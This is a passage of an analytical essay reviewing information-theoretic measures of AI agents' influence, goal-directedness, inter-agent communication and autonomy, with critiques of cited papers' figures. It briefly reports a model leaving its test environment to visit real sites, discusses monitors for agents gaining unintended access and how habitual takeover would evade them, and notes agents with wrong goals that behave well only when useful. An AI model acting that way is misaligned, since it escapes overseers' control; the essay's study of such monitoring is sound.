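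Unreliable tools also reduce the capacity. If each tool fails on one call in five and all the tools return the same error message, the result identifies the tool only 80% of the time, so the capacity is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 bits. Repairing the tools would restore the capacity to 2 bits without any change to the agent. Letting the agent retry once after an error would cut the failures to one in 25 and raise the capacity to 1.92 bits.

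Empowerment can also be defined over sequences of actions. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (Kobayashi, 2026) does this to guide exploration by simulated robots. If an agent makes three calls, each to one of four tools, there are 64 possible sequences, so the capacity could be as high as 6 bits. It would normally be lower, since looking up an order and then tracking a parcel leaves the account in the same state as tracking the parcel first.

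Capacity depends on how many distinguishable results an agent can produce, regardless of their importance. An agent that picks one of 1,024 stored greetings has 10 bits of influence over the next message, while an agent that decides whether to transfer half a million dollars has 1 bit of influence over the transfer.

### Influence under the agent's own policy

Because capacity is a maximum over all ways of acting, two agents with the same tools have the same capacity, even if one of them calls the same tool forever. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, therefore measure *effective empowerment*, which uses the actions that the agent actually takes:

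E = average over states s of I(A; S* | S = s)

S* is a state chosen at random from the agent's future, with nearer states more likely. The probability that it is k steps ahead is (1 − γ)γ^k, so with γ = 0.9 it is nine steps ahead on average.

In a small game, a researcher can estimate this by counting how often each action leads to each later state. Counting fails with ordinary text because it treats "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different states. Song and colleagues use a language model to turn each observation into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then train small neural networks to pick, from a batch of observations, the one that came later in the run. The networks learn one score from the current observation alone and another from the observation and the action together. The average difference between the scores estimates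 how much information the action adds. For example, if the true later observation had a probability of 0.2 given the current observation and 0.4 given the action as well, that case would contribute log₂(0.4/0.2) = 1 bit.

The estimates were checked on two text-based games: a five-by-five grid where an agent moves around boxes, and the Towers of Hanoi with four disks. In the grid game, the agent's empowerment was lowest when fixed boxes confined it to two squares, higher when it had an open route, and highest when it could push the boxes. Rank correlations between the estimates and direct counts ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate empowerment from a definition and a summary of the data worked much worse, giving values 10 to 25 times too high.

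The evidence that the method copes with varied wording is mixed. Song and colleagues tested it on Towers of Hanoi states that a language model had paraphrased, and report a root-mean-square error of 0.127 bits per state, slightly lower than with the original wording. But they also report an average empowerment of 0.025 bits on the paraphrased text, when the true value was 0.295. That is a gap of 0.27 bits, and a root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the average error over the same states, so the two results must weight the states differently or come from different runs.

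### An agent that always takes the right action

The information that actions carry about the future can't exceed the entropy of the actions themselves:

I(A; S* | S) ≤ H(A | S)

If a refund agent always takes the single right action in each state, H(A | S) is zero, so its effective empowerment is also zero. An agent that picked tools at random would score up to 2 bits, so the measure, taken literally, would rank it above the perfect agent.

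Song and colleagues don't discuss this case directly, but their experiments avoid it by giving the agent many goals and leaving those goals out of the estimator's data. An agent on the same square moves left in one run and right in another because its destination is different. In the shop, this would mean recording the order page but not the customer's request. If the four kinds of request are equally common and the agent always picks the matching tool, its effective empowerment rises from 0 to 2 bits. With requests in the proportions 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, it would be 1.75 bits, and if every customer wanted a parcel tracked, it would be zero again. The score therefore depends on the operational profile, just as a failure rate does.

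Leaving the goal out of the recorded state also makes association look like influence. Suppose all four tools are broken and each customer repeats her request. The agent's choice of tool then predicts her next message perfectly, so the result is 2 bits even though the agent has had no effect on her. If the recorded state included her request, the result would correctly be zero. A subtler case is an agent that reads the gift-card policy before it issues a gift-card refund. Reading the policy changes nothing in the account, but it predicts the refund because it reveals what the agent is about to do. To isolate the influence of one action, a tester would have to choose that action at random and see how later events change.

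A theorem links empowerment to reward, but it says little about very good agents. Song and colleagues adapt it from earlier work by Myers and others. It assumes that rewards are spread evenly over all possible states, that the agent can reach every state, and that it chooses better actions more often without ever being certain to choose them. A number β sets how strongly it prefers the better ones. For long horizons,

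√E ≤ (β / e) × J,

where J is the average reward plus a bonus for varied actions. High empowerment therefore guarantees a certain reward, but low empowerment doesn't imply a low one. As the agent approaches perfect choices, β grows without limit and the guaranteed reward shrinks to zero.

### Does empowerment track success?

Empowerment correlated with reward in both games. Removing the instruction to reason step by step cut empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Towers of Hanoi. Both games suit the theory because Song and colleagues chose the goals at random from the available states.

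They then tested four models on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites, and reported rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between empowerment and reward on three of the four sites. With only four models, a rank correlation can't fall between 0.8 and 1, so these figures must include more data points. The extra points may come from counting the estimator's three training runs as separate results, which would add little independent evidence. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39. Unrelated data would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in seven.

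The reward in these comparisons is discounted, so a model that takes longer to succeed earns less. This affects the results for three of OpenAI's models on the site modelled on Reddit.

| Model | Success rate | Steps in successful runs | Discounted reward | Effective empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 21.2 | 0.015 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 14.2% | 13.6 | 0.054 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 17.1% | 19.7 | 0.032 | 0.39 |

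o3 succeeded most often but had the lowest empowerment. The fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, did poorly on this site but had about as much empowerment as GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 41% of its runs it left the test copy and visited outside sites, mostly the real Reddit, which gave it more places to go. This counts against empowerment as a measure of ability. As a measure of influence it arguably worked, since anyone monitoring an agent would want to know that it had left the test environment.

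Empowerment had no clear relationship with reward on a copy of an online shop. Song and colleagues suggest that the models could reach the right pages but struggled to reason about prices.

They also tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on τ-bench. In the airline tasks, empowerment rose with model size from 0.59 to 0.74 bits and ranked the models in the same order as reward, though the rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six. In the retail tasks, where the models passed only 3% to 7% of the time, the smaller models had higher empowerment. These models called tools that didn't exist and got a variety of error messages. If four invalid calls each produce a different error, the error identifies the call and the capacity is 2 bits, even though no order has changed. Defining the state as the contents of the shop's accounts, instead of the text that the agent sees, could avoid this.

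Even so, empowerment correlated more strongly with reward than simpler statistics did. Across the six combinations of model and task type in τ-bench, its correlation with reward was 0.71, compared with −0.54 for the entropy of the agent's actions.

### Detecting influential actions

Song and colleagues also estimate empowerment for single actions, which might help a monitor find important moments in a run. They removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so the agent had to find a username and password and type them in. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 tasks. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits for typing valid details and −0.094 bits for typing invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the negative average means that estimation errors are fairly large compared with the effect. The difference between valid and invalid details was statistically significant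 for passwords but not for usernames.

They present this as a way to detect an agent gaining more access than intended. But if they used the system prompt they published, they had told the agent where to find the passwords, so logging in was part of its task.

A monitor of this kind would also miss habitual behaviour. An action that an agent takes with probability π has a true score of at most log₂(1/π). An agent that enters a valid password half the time can score up to 1 bit, while one that does it 99% of the time can score at most 0.015 bits. An agent that took control of an account at every opportunity would therefore score close to zero, unless the estimator also had data from agents that behaved differently.

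### Bi-predictability

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, ask about influence in both directions: how well the state and action predict the outcome, and how well the outcome reveals the state and action. Three of the five authors, including Hafez, work for the company Semarx Research, and the paper proposes a monitoring system based on the measure, so the paper is not an independent evaluation.

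They define *bi-predictability* as

P = I(S, A; S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)],

where S is the state before the action. *Forward uncertainty*, H(S′ | S, A), is what remains unknown about the outcome for someone who knows the state and action. *Backward uncertainty*, H(S, A | S′), is what remains unknown about the state and action for someone who sees only the outcome.

The four-tool examples show the difference. In the table below, the agent always starts from the same state and uses each tool equally often.

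| Case | Shared information (bits) | Forward uncertainty | Backward uncertainty | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every tool has a distinct result | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Two tools have the same result | 1.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| One call in five fails with the same error | 1.60 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

Hafez and colleagues prove that P can't exceed 1/2 in a classical system. A system that chooses actions can reach this ceiling, although they claim it can't. For example, if S and A are independent fair coin tosses and S′ records both, the shared information is 2 bits and the total entropy is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 bits, so P is 1/2.

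The claim does hold when the state has the same entropy before and after the action, as it roughly does for a system in steady operation. If that entropy is h, the shared information is at most h, so

P ≤ h / (2h + H(A)),

which is below 1/2 whenever the actions vary at all. The reason is simply that H(A) increases the denominator. If the agent also tossed a coin at every step, recorded the result as part of its action and ignored it, P would fall even though its influence had not changed.

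Their definition of agency rules out the coin example. It requires the action to vary, to affect the outcome, and to produce an asymmetry ΔH, which is forward uncertainty minus backward uncertainty. P reaches its ceiling of 1/2 only when both uncertainties are zero, so any system with a non-zero ΔH is below that ceiling.

ΔH is also less informative than it looks, because the terms that connect actions to outcomes cancel:

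ΔH = H(S′ | S, A) − H(S, A | S′) = H(S′) − H(S, A).

Randomly reassigning outcomes to different actions would destroy any link between them but leave ΔH unchanged. Hafez and colleagues found a ΔH near zero for a simulated double pendulum, which takes no actions, and took this as support for their theory. Without actions, ΔH is H(S′) − H(S). In a window of 300 time steps, S′ is the same series as S shifted by one step, so the two entropies are nearly equal for almost any signal, including noise.

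### The value of 0.33

Hafez and colleagues measured a P of 0.33 and a ΔH of −0.56 bits for a simulated running robot. They attribute the drop in P from the pendulum's 0.48 to the robot's agency, but too little data could produce nearly the same P. If every state, action and outcome in a window of N samples is unique, each variable has a plug-in entropy of log₂ N. The estimated shared information is also log₂ N, so P is exactly 1/3 whether or not the robot has any influence.

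The robot has 17 state variables and 6 action variables. The researchers sorted the values of each into three bins, then combined the variables by body part. If a symbol contains all the variables, there are 3^17, or about 129 million, possible states and 729 possible actions, but each window has only 300 samples. They report that four bins gave unreliable entropies, and that bins holding equal numbers of samples gave flat, uninformative results. One would expect flat results if nearly every symbol were unique.

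The samples can't all have been unique, because ΔH would then have been zero, but they could have come close. If every combination of state and action were unique, H(S, A) would be log₂ 300 = 8.23 bits, and a ΔH of −0.56 would put the entropy of the outcomes at 7.67 bits. With a similar entropy for the states and 7.9 bits for the actions, P would be 0.33. The published figures are therefore consistent with a nearly saturated estimate, but also with a robot whose actions do affect what happens next.

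Shuffling the outcomes within each window and recalculating P would help to separate the two explanations. P should fall if it reflected a real link between actions and outcomes, but it would stay near 0.33 if the estimate was saturated. Hafez and colleagues report no such check, so their 0.33 is weak evidence about agency.

### Detecting disturbances

A change in P could still be a useful warning even if P's absolute value means little. Hafez and colleagues tested 21 trained versions of the robot with eight disturbances, such as a 10% increase in gravity or noise in the sensors. They compared monitoring reward with monitoring a combination of P, ΔH, forward uncertainty and backward uncertainty. A method was counted as detecting a disturbance if a signal moved more than three standard deviations from its earlier average.

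| Result | Combined monitor | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbances detected | 89.3% | 44.0% |
| Median delay | 42 windows | 184 windows |

The combined monitor can raise an alarm on any of four signals, while monitoring reward alone uses only one. In any window, a normally distributed signal has a 0.27% chance of being far enough from its average to raise an alarm. The disturbed part of each run fits 120 separate windows, so one signal would raise at least one false alarm in about 28% of runs, and four independent signals would do so in about 73%. These figures are rough because the signals are related and the actual windows overlap, but much of the apparent detection could be chance. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for undisturbed runs.

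The delays for single signals are a fairer comparison. The median delay was 74 windows for P alone and 67 to 75 for the other three, still well below the 184 for reward. This suggests that the signals do respond sooner, though again a signal that raises more false alarms will also appear faster. The paper also reports excluding five of the 21 robots because their behaviour was unstable before the disturbance. This is inconsistent with its total of 168 trials, which equals eight disturbances for each of the 21 robots.

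Hafez and colleagues then applied the measure to conversations in which Llama 3.1 8B played a student and Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini played a teacher. S was the conversation so far, A was the student's reply and S′ was the teacher's next message. They inserted contradictions, changes of topic and irrelevant remarks, and report that P and ΔH detected all of them. Across 34 combinations of test, teacher and settings, P correlated significantly with the similarity of the messages in 29, but with another model's rating of their quality in only 15.

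They calculated these values from the frequencies of words and parts of words. A joint entropy requires pairing the words of one message with those of another, and the paper doesn't explain how it does this. A sudden remark about a sandwich changes the vocabulary, so a simple count of new words might detect it too. For the shop, the weak relationship with quality matters more. An agent that began to refund $79 on every $84 kettle could keep the same P, because its actions would still lead predictably to their results.

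Hafez and colleagues conclude that current AI has agency but not intelligence, partly because they define intelligence to include monitoring P, which current systems don't do. Their proposed monitor would also adjust an agent's inputs and actions when P changed, but they did not test these adjustments.

### Influence and goal-directedness

An agent can affect its environment without pursuing a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures an agent's pursuit of a goal by how well that goal predicts the agent's actions. This follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps predict the system's behaviour.

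To turn a goal into predictions, they express it as a utility function, which gives each outcome a score. For every level of average utility that an agent could achieve, they find the most random way of acting that achieves it. For a single decision, this policy chooses action a in state s with a probability proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of a in s).

If β is zero, the policy is completely random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best action. *Maximum-entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, is the predictive accuracy of the best-fitting policy of this kind, minus the accuracy of a uniform guess:

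MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)],

where n is the number of available actions. The score for a run adds up this quantity over all its decisions.

One example is a mouse with cheese on its left or right. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time fits a policy with the same 80% preference, and scores 0.28 bits (0.19 nats in the paper, which uses natural logarithms). A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit, and so does one that always runs away from it, because the cheese's position predicts both mice's movements equally well.

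The same calculation for the refund agent shows how influence and goal-directedness differ. The agent's four tools have distinct results, one tool is right for each request, and the state includes the request.

| Agent | Capacity (bits) | Effective empowerment over one step (bits) | Goal-directedness (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the right tool | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Picks it 80% of the time, otherwise a random wrong one | 2 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
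| Picks tools at random | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In this simple case the last two columns always add up to 2 bits, since any variation that the goal doesn't explain counts as empowerment. Both measures are zero when an agent has no influence. MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent has zero goal-directedness towards anything it can't affect.

Easy goals give lower scores. If two of the four tools would satisfy the customer, an agent that always picks a satisfactory one scores 1 bit instead of 2, because a random agent would succeed half the time. Scores also fell when MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small simulated grid.

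The result also depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any agent that behaves predictably gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes, so applying MEG to a language model's own text would reveal little. If the researcher overlooks what the agent is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. Calculating MEG requires running other policies in the same environment, so a shop couldn't do it from its logs alone. It would need a simulator of its customers and accounts.

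### Goal-directedness in language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures of this kind mix up effort with ability. An agent that chooses the wrong tool may be pursuing the right goal badly. They define goal-directedness as the share of its ability that a model uses:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result given its abilities − random result).

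In March and April 2025, researchers tested eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on tasks with simulated blocks. In one task, the model had to choose two blocks that would make the tallest possible tower. It could measure each block's height as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. The researchers tested each model's measuring ability separately, then simulated the towers it would build with errors of the same size. If towers of two random blocks average 15 cm, the model's actual towers average 16.5 cm, and full use of its measuring ability would give an average of 17 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

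Most models did not use their full ability, especially for gathering information. They took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use, and motivational prompts helped only somewhat. The method needs a task that can be split into parts, with skills that can be measured separately. Handling a refund might qualify, since a shop could test whether the agent can read the policy and calculate the amount before testing whether it does both during a long dispute.

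*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the moves of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B with the best possible moves in simulated grids. The model did worse in larger and more crowded grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a key was needed to open a door on the way to the target, the model always collected it and reached the target. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it.

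The goal of reaching the target therefore explained the model's behaviour well, but not completely. Arghal and colleagues also point out that comparing actions alone can't rule out a system that has the wrong goal but might behave well whenever that is useful to it. They therefore also examined the model's internal activity, and decoded from it a rough map of the grid and some of the model's planned moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with that map. A shop can't make the same check on a closed commercial model, because the provider doesn't give customers access to the model's internal activity.

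## Information passed between agents

Some systems divide a task between several agents, which share what they know only through messages. Suppose a customer has exchanged 40 emails with a shop about a broken kettle. One model summarizes the emails in a paragraph, and another uses that summary to decide on the refund. Research assistants and coding tools often work this way, with small, cheap models reading long documents and a larger model writing the answer. When the decision is wrong, the shop needs to know whether the first model lost information in the summary or the second model misused it.

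### What a summary can hold

Let X be the emails, Z the summary and Y the decision. The information that X shares with Z and Y together can be split in two ways:

I(X; Z, Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z) = I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y)

If the deciding model works from the summary alone, its decision reveals nothing more about the emails to someone who already has the summary, so I(X; Y | Z) is zero. I(X; Z | Y) can't be negative. Therefore

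I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z).

Processing a message can't add information about its source, a result called the *data processing inequality*. The summary also can't hold more information about the emails than the emails do, because I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z) is at most H(X).

The same limit applies to a single fact. Suppose half of all customers qualify for a refund and the emails always show whether a customer does, so the emails hold 1 bit about eligibility. If the summary omits the decisive detail in 10% of disputes, 0.9 bits remain. If it instead gives the wrong answer in 10% of disputes, only 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits remain, because the reader can't tell which summaries are wrong.

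The limit does not apply if the deciding model opens the emails itself. A summariser that looks up the delivery date elsewhere can also add information about whether the customer qualifies, though not about the emails.

### Why a shorter text can still help

The inequality limits what an ideal reader could learn, but language models often use long texts badly, a problem researchers call *context rot*. Suppose a model that reads all 40 emails decides correctly 85% of the time, with errors equally likely in both directions. Its decisions carry 0.39 bits about whether the customer qualifies. If a summariser gets the key fact right 95% of the time and the deciding model follows the summary, the decisions carry 0.71 bits. Both figures are consistent with the inequality, since the emails contain 1 bit.

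*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) compares answers based on summaries with answers based on the full text. On LongHealth, a set of questions about the long medical records of 20 fictional patients, answers based on summaries from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were 4 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's answers from the full records. The summariser also had to read the full records, but it was given the question and could look for the relevant parts. On financial reports, answers based on summaries from models of the same size reached 97% of GPT-4o's accuracy with the full text, so summarising gave no advantage there.

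### Estimating the information in a summary

He and colleagues wanted to measure a summary's quality without running the whole system. Their estimator compares the probability of a summary z given its own document with its average probability given all N documents in a sample:

Î = average of log₂ [ p(z | own document) / ((1/N) Σ p(z | document l)) ]

Suppose a summary has a probability of 10^(−60) given the emails it summarizes and 10^(−62) given each of three other customers' emails. The average over the four is about 0.26 × 10^(−60), so the estimate is log₂ 3.88 = 1.96 bits. A summary vague enough to fit all four customers equally well would score zero.

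The estimate cannot exceed log₂ N, which is 2 bits in this example and 4.32 bits for the 20 documents in each of the three question-answering tests. A medical record of over 5,000 words may share far more information than that with its summary. The estimator must underestimate any true value above the cap, although He and colleagues call it unbiased. It mainly measures how well a summary identifies its document among 20. In one case from their list of errors, the question was where a patient's cancer had spread. The summary gave her name and date of birth but reduced metastases in her lungs, liver, heart, muscles and bones to "multiple metastases". Her date of birth alone could still earn the summary a high score.

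*Information per token* is the estimate divided by the summary's length. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 summariser conveyed 5.5 times as much information per token as a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and its summaries were 4.6 times shorter. If both ratios describe the same summaries, the larger model conveyed about 1.2 times as much information in total (5.5/4.6), and most of its gain in information per token came from shorter summaries.

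The tests covered medical records, financial reports, research papers, chat histories and web pages. The summarisers came from the Llama-3, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3 families, with some tests of Qwen-3, and the answering models ranged from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to a 405-billion-parameter Llama and GPT-4o. The headline correlation of −0.84 is between the information in Llama summaries of web pages and *perplexity*, not accuracy. Perplexity measures how unexpected a model finds the correct answer, so lower is better. For accuracy, He and colleagues fitted curves in which errors fall towards a floor as information per token rises. Larger summarisers both conveyed more information and led to better answers, so neither result shows that the estimate could be used to pick the better of two summaries from equally large models.

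| Change | Effect on LongHealth accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 summariser from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | 60% higher |
| Llama answering model from 70 to 405 billion parameters | At most 12% higher |

He et al. conclude that developers should put computing power into the summariser first. The larger Qwen summariser needed only 1.3% more computation per summary because its summaries were much shorter. The comparison somewhat favours enlarging the summariser, since it starts from a very small model while the answering model starts from a capable one. But in a regression that included answering models as small as 1 billion parameters, the summariser's size still mattered more than the answering model's, and the summariser's model family mattered most.

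On 20 research tasks, GPT-4o scored 2.3% higher when a 14-billion-parameter model summarised the search results for it than when it read them unsummarised, and the API cost was 28% as high. This figure excludes the summariser's computing cost, because the researchers ran that model themselves.

A shop's traces would normally include the emails and the summary but not the probabilities the estimator needs. For 20 summaries of each of 20 documents, the estimator needs 8,000 probabilities, most of them for summaries paired with the wrong document. The shop could calculate these later with an open-weight model. He and colleagues used a substitute model in most of their tests because the smallest summarisers sometimes gave nonsense a high probability. Changing the substitute moved all the estimates up or down but did not change the trend with summariser size, so estimates can be compared only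 if they use the same substitute. For refunds, it would be simpler to check whether each summary keeps the delivery date, the price and the fault.

### What agents share and what appears only jointly

When several agents contribute to an outcome, their information may overlap, or it may be useful only in combination. Suppose two agents share a button that switches a parcel between held and released. Each agent independently presses it once with probability ½. The parcel's status changes if exactly one of them presses, a rule called *exclusive or*. Knowing only one agent's choice leaves the odds of a change even, so neither choice alone gives any information about the outcome. The two choices together determine the outcome, so knowing both gives 1 bit.

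*Partial information decomposition* divides the information that two sources X₁ and X₂ give about an outcome T into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; T) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either source alone, and synergistic information only from both together. Each source alone gives its unique information plus the redundant information, and the two together give all four parts. This makes three equations with four unknowns, so the researcher must also define redundancy. In 2010, Williams and Beer proposed taking the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources give about each value of T, then averaging over the values of T. The table shows the results for two agents that each act or don't act with equal probability.

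| Outcome T | Each agent alone (bits) | Both together | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents always act alike, and T is their shared choice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| T occurs if exactly one acts | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| T occurs only if both act | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0.5 |
| T is a list of both agents' separate choices | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is a known weakness of the definition. The two agents have nothing to do with each other and each provides its own half of the list, yet the calculation finds 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. Solving the three equations shows why:

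synergistic = I(X₁, X₂; T) − I(X₁; T) − I(X₂; T) + redundant

Any overestimate of redundancy therefore raises the synergy by the same amount.

*Time-delayed mutual information* measures how much information the agents' current states give about a later state. Like any mutual information, it measures association, so it can be high for two agents that never communicate but read the same order page. An analyst would isolate the effect of a message M on the receiver's action A by calculating I(M; A | S), where S is everything else the receiver knew.

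### Ten agents guessing a number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) used these tools to ask whether a group of agents is more than a collection of individuals. In the experiment, each of ten agents guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the guesses add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

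Agents that all reason alike usually fail to reach the target total. If the target is 137 and all ten agents guess 13, the total is 130. If they all then guess 14, it is 140. They can reach 137 only if some agents guess different numbers, such as three guessing 13 and seven guessing 14.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules and advice to search by halving the range. In the second, they also received a persona, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. In the third, they received a persona and an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement them. For each pair of agents, Riedl calculated the synergy between their current guesses and their joint next guesses. He also measured how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error.

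| Result | Rules only | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents predict the group's next error better than the control | No | No | Yes |
| A third agent adds to the best pair's prediction | Slightly | No | No |

Agents also developed more distinct and stable habits when they had personas, and more so when they were told to think about others. Riedl concludes that prompts can turn a collection of agents into a coordinated group. But the success rate did not differ significantly between the three conditions, so the instructions did not clearly help the groups win.

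In Riedl's regression, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but their combination did (p = 0.014). *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) cites this result to illustrate that coordination needs both common aims and different contributions. The evidence is weak, since Riedl notes that synergy and redundancy often depend on each other and arise alongside performance. His estimate of how much the instruction to think about others helped by raising synergy was just short of significance (p = 0.053).

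The synergy results have a more basic problem. The outcome is the pair's joint next state, so the calculation resembles the last row of the earlier table, and two unconnected agents would show synergy if each continued its own pattern of guesses. The paper's main text describes a suitable control, which keeps each agent's pattern but breaks the alignment between agents. The appendix instead describes shuffling short blocks of rounds for all the agents together, which disrupts each agent's own pattern. If the analysis followed the appendix, unconnected agents could show more synergy than the control. Riedl repeated the test with a definition he calls conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy, but overestimating redundancy makes synergy look larger.

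He also tested whether the group's total error predicted its own future better than the agents' separate guesses did:

I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next),

where V is the group's error and Xₖ is agent k's guess. Only about 3.5% of groups passed this test individually at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. The positive finding comes from pooling the groups, whose typical score was slightly above the control.

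Short games make all of these estimates fragile. Riedl reduced each guess to "high" or "low", which leaves 16 combinations of current and next guesses for each pair, but a 15-round game provides only 14 transitions. When he used three levels and removed each agent's linear trend, he found synergy in the groups with only rules or personas but not in those told to think about others. When he instead removed the behaviour expected from agents that halve the range, he found the reverse. He gives more weight to the second version because it is stricter, but a conclusion that depends on this choice needs confirmation on other tasks.

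### Overhead and error amplification

Developers more often describe groups of agents with simpler measures. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of group across 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. The groups usually had three working agents, which either worked independently and had their outputs joined, debated with each other, reported to an orchestrating agent, or both debated and reported to an orchestrating agent (the hybrid design). Every design had the same budget of reasoning tokens. The last row below is calculated from the success rates.

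| Measure | Single | Independent | Debate | Orchestrator | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Turns per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Overhead (extra turns) | 0% | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Messages per turn | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Redundancy | 0 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Error amplification in traces | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
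| Failure rate relative to a single agent | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

Kim and colleagues describe the error amplification of 17.2 as the extra computational work caused by coordination failures, estimated from the tokens in traces, but their definition includes no formula. The figure can't mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent, because a single agent already fails 53% of the time. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3, and calculating it from the averages in the table gives 0.98 to 1.18. A shop should use this ratio, which it can calculate from outcomes.

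Results also varied widely between tasks. An orchestrated group scored 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could study news, filings and operations in parallel. On a crafting game that requires steps in a fixed order, independent agents scored 70% lower than a single agent. The data processing inequality helps to explain why dividing work can hurt performance. A single agent keeps its whole history, while a group must compress what each member knows into messages. Dividing the work helps when the agents gather enough extra information to make up for what is lost in the messages.

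The coordination measures explain little of these differences. Kim and colleagues gave each design one value per measure and used that value for every benchmark, so a regression can't easily separate the effect of overhead from the effects of the design's other features. None of the five coordination measures had a significant effect on its own. Model ability, number of tools and number of agents explained 36.0% of the variance in held-out results, and the full regression with all the coordination measures explained 37.3%.

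None of the measures in the table is strictly an information measure, because none is calculated from a probability distribution over messages or outcomes. Overhead and messages per turn are counts. Redundancy is the average similarity between numerical representations of the agents' outputs, although Kim and colleagues elsewhere define it as the share of subtasks that more than one agent performed. Two agents that both write "I can't tell" would have very similar outputs but give no information about the answer.

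They also report an *information gain* from coordination:

ΔI = ½ log (variance of success before / variance of success after)

The score's formula uses the variance p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of success. The formula gives the reduction in entropy for a variable with a normal distribution, but success is a yes-or-no outcome. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the formula gives 2.3 bits, although the outcome had only 1 bit of uncertainty at p = 0.5. The reported average of 1.4 bits for successful financial tasks therefore can't be a reduction in the entropy of success. The score may still be a useful index, since it averaged only 0.4 in failed tasks.

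The paper does calculate a true entropy for the words that agents share, about 1.8 bits in successful financial tasks. It measures how varied the shared vocabulary is, but agents can use the same words without learning anything from each other. A shop could test a message's influence more directly by rerunning the receiving agent with the message removed or replaced by one from another case. If the agent's decisions never change, the message adds overhead without affecting the refund.

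## Dependence on human input and intervention

An agent that gets every refund right may still need staff to approve each payment, while a less accurate agent may pay without asking anyone. Most people would call the second agent more *autonomous*, but they use the word in at least three senses: working for a long time without help, acting without approval, and behaving in ways that human input does not determine. The three invented agents below each score high in one sense and low in the other two.

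| Agent | Works long without help | Acts without approval | Behaviour not determined by human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies records to a new database overnight by following a script; staff approve the switch | High | Low | Low |
| Pays small refunds in 30 seconds by applying a written rule | Low | High | Low |
| Devises its own offers to win back lost customers; staff approve each message | Low | Low | High |

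### Counting interventions

The simplest measures count how often a person steps in. *Interventions per run* is the number of interventions divided by the number of runs, and *mean time between interventions* is operating time divided by the number of interventions. If staff step in 30 times while the refund agent handles 600 requests over 15 hours, it has 0.05 interventions per run and a mean time between interventions of half an hour. An intervention could be an approval, a correction or an answer to the agent's question, so the term needs to be defined before interventions are counted, just as "failure" does before failures are counted.

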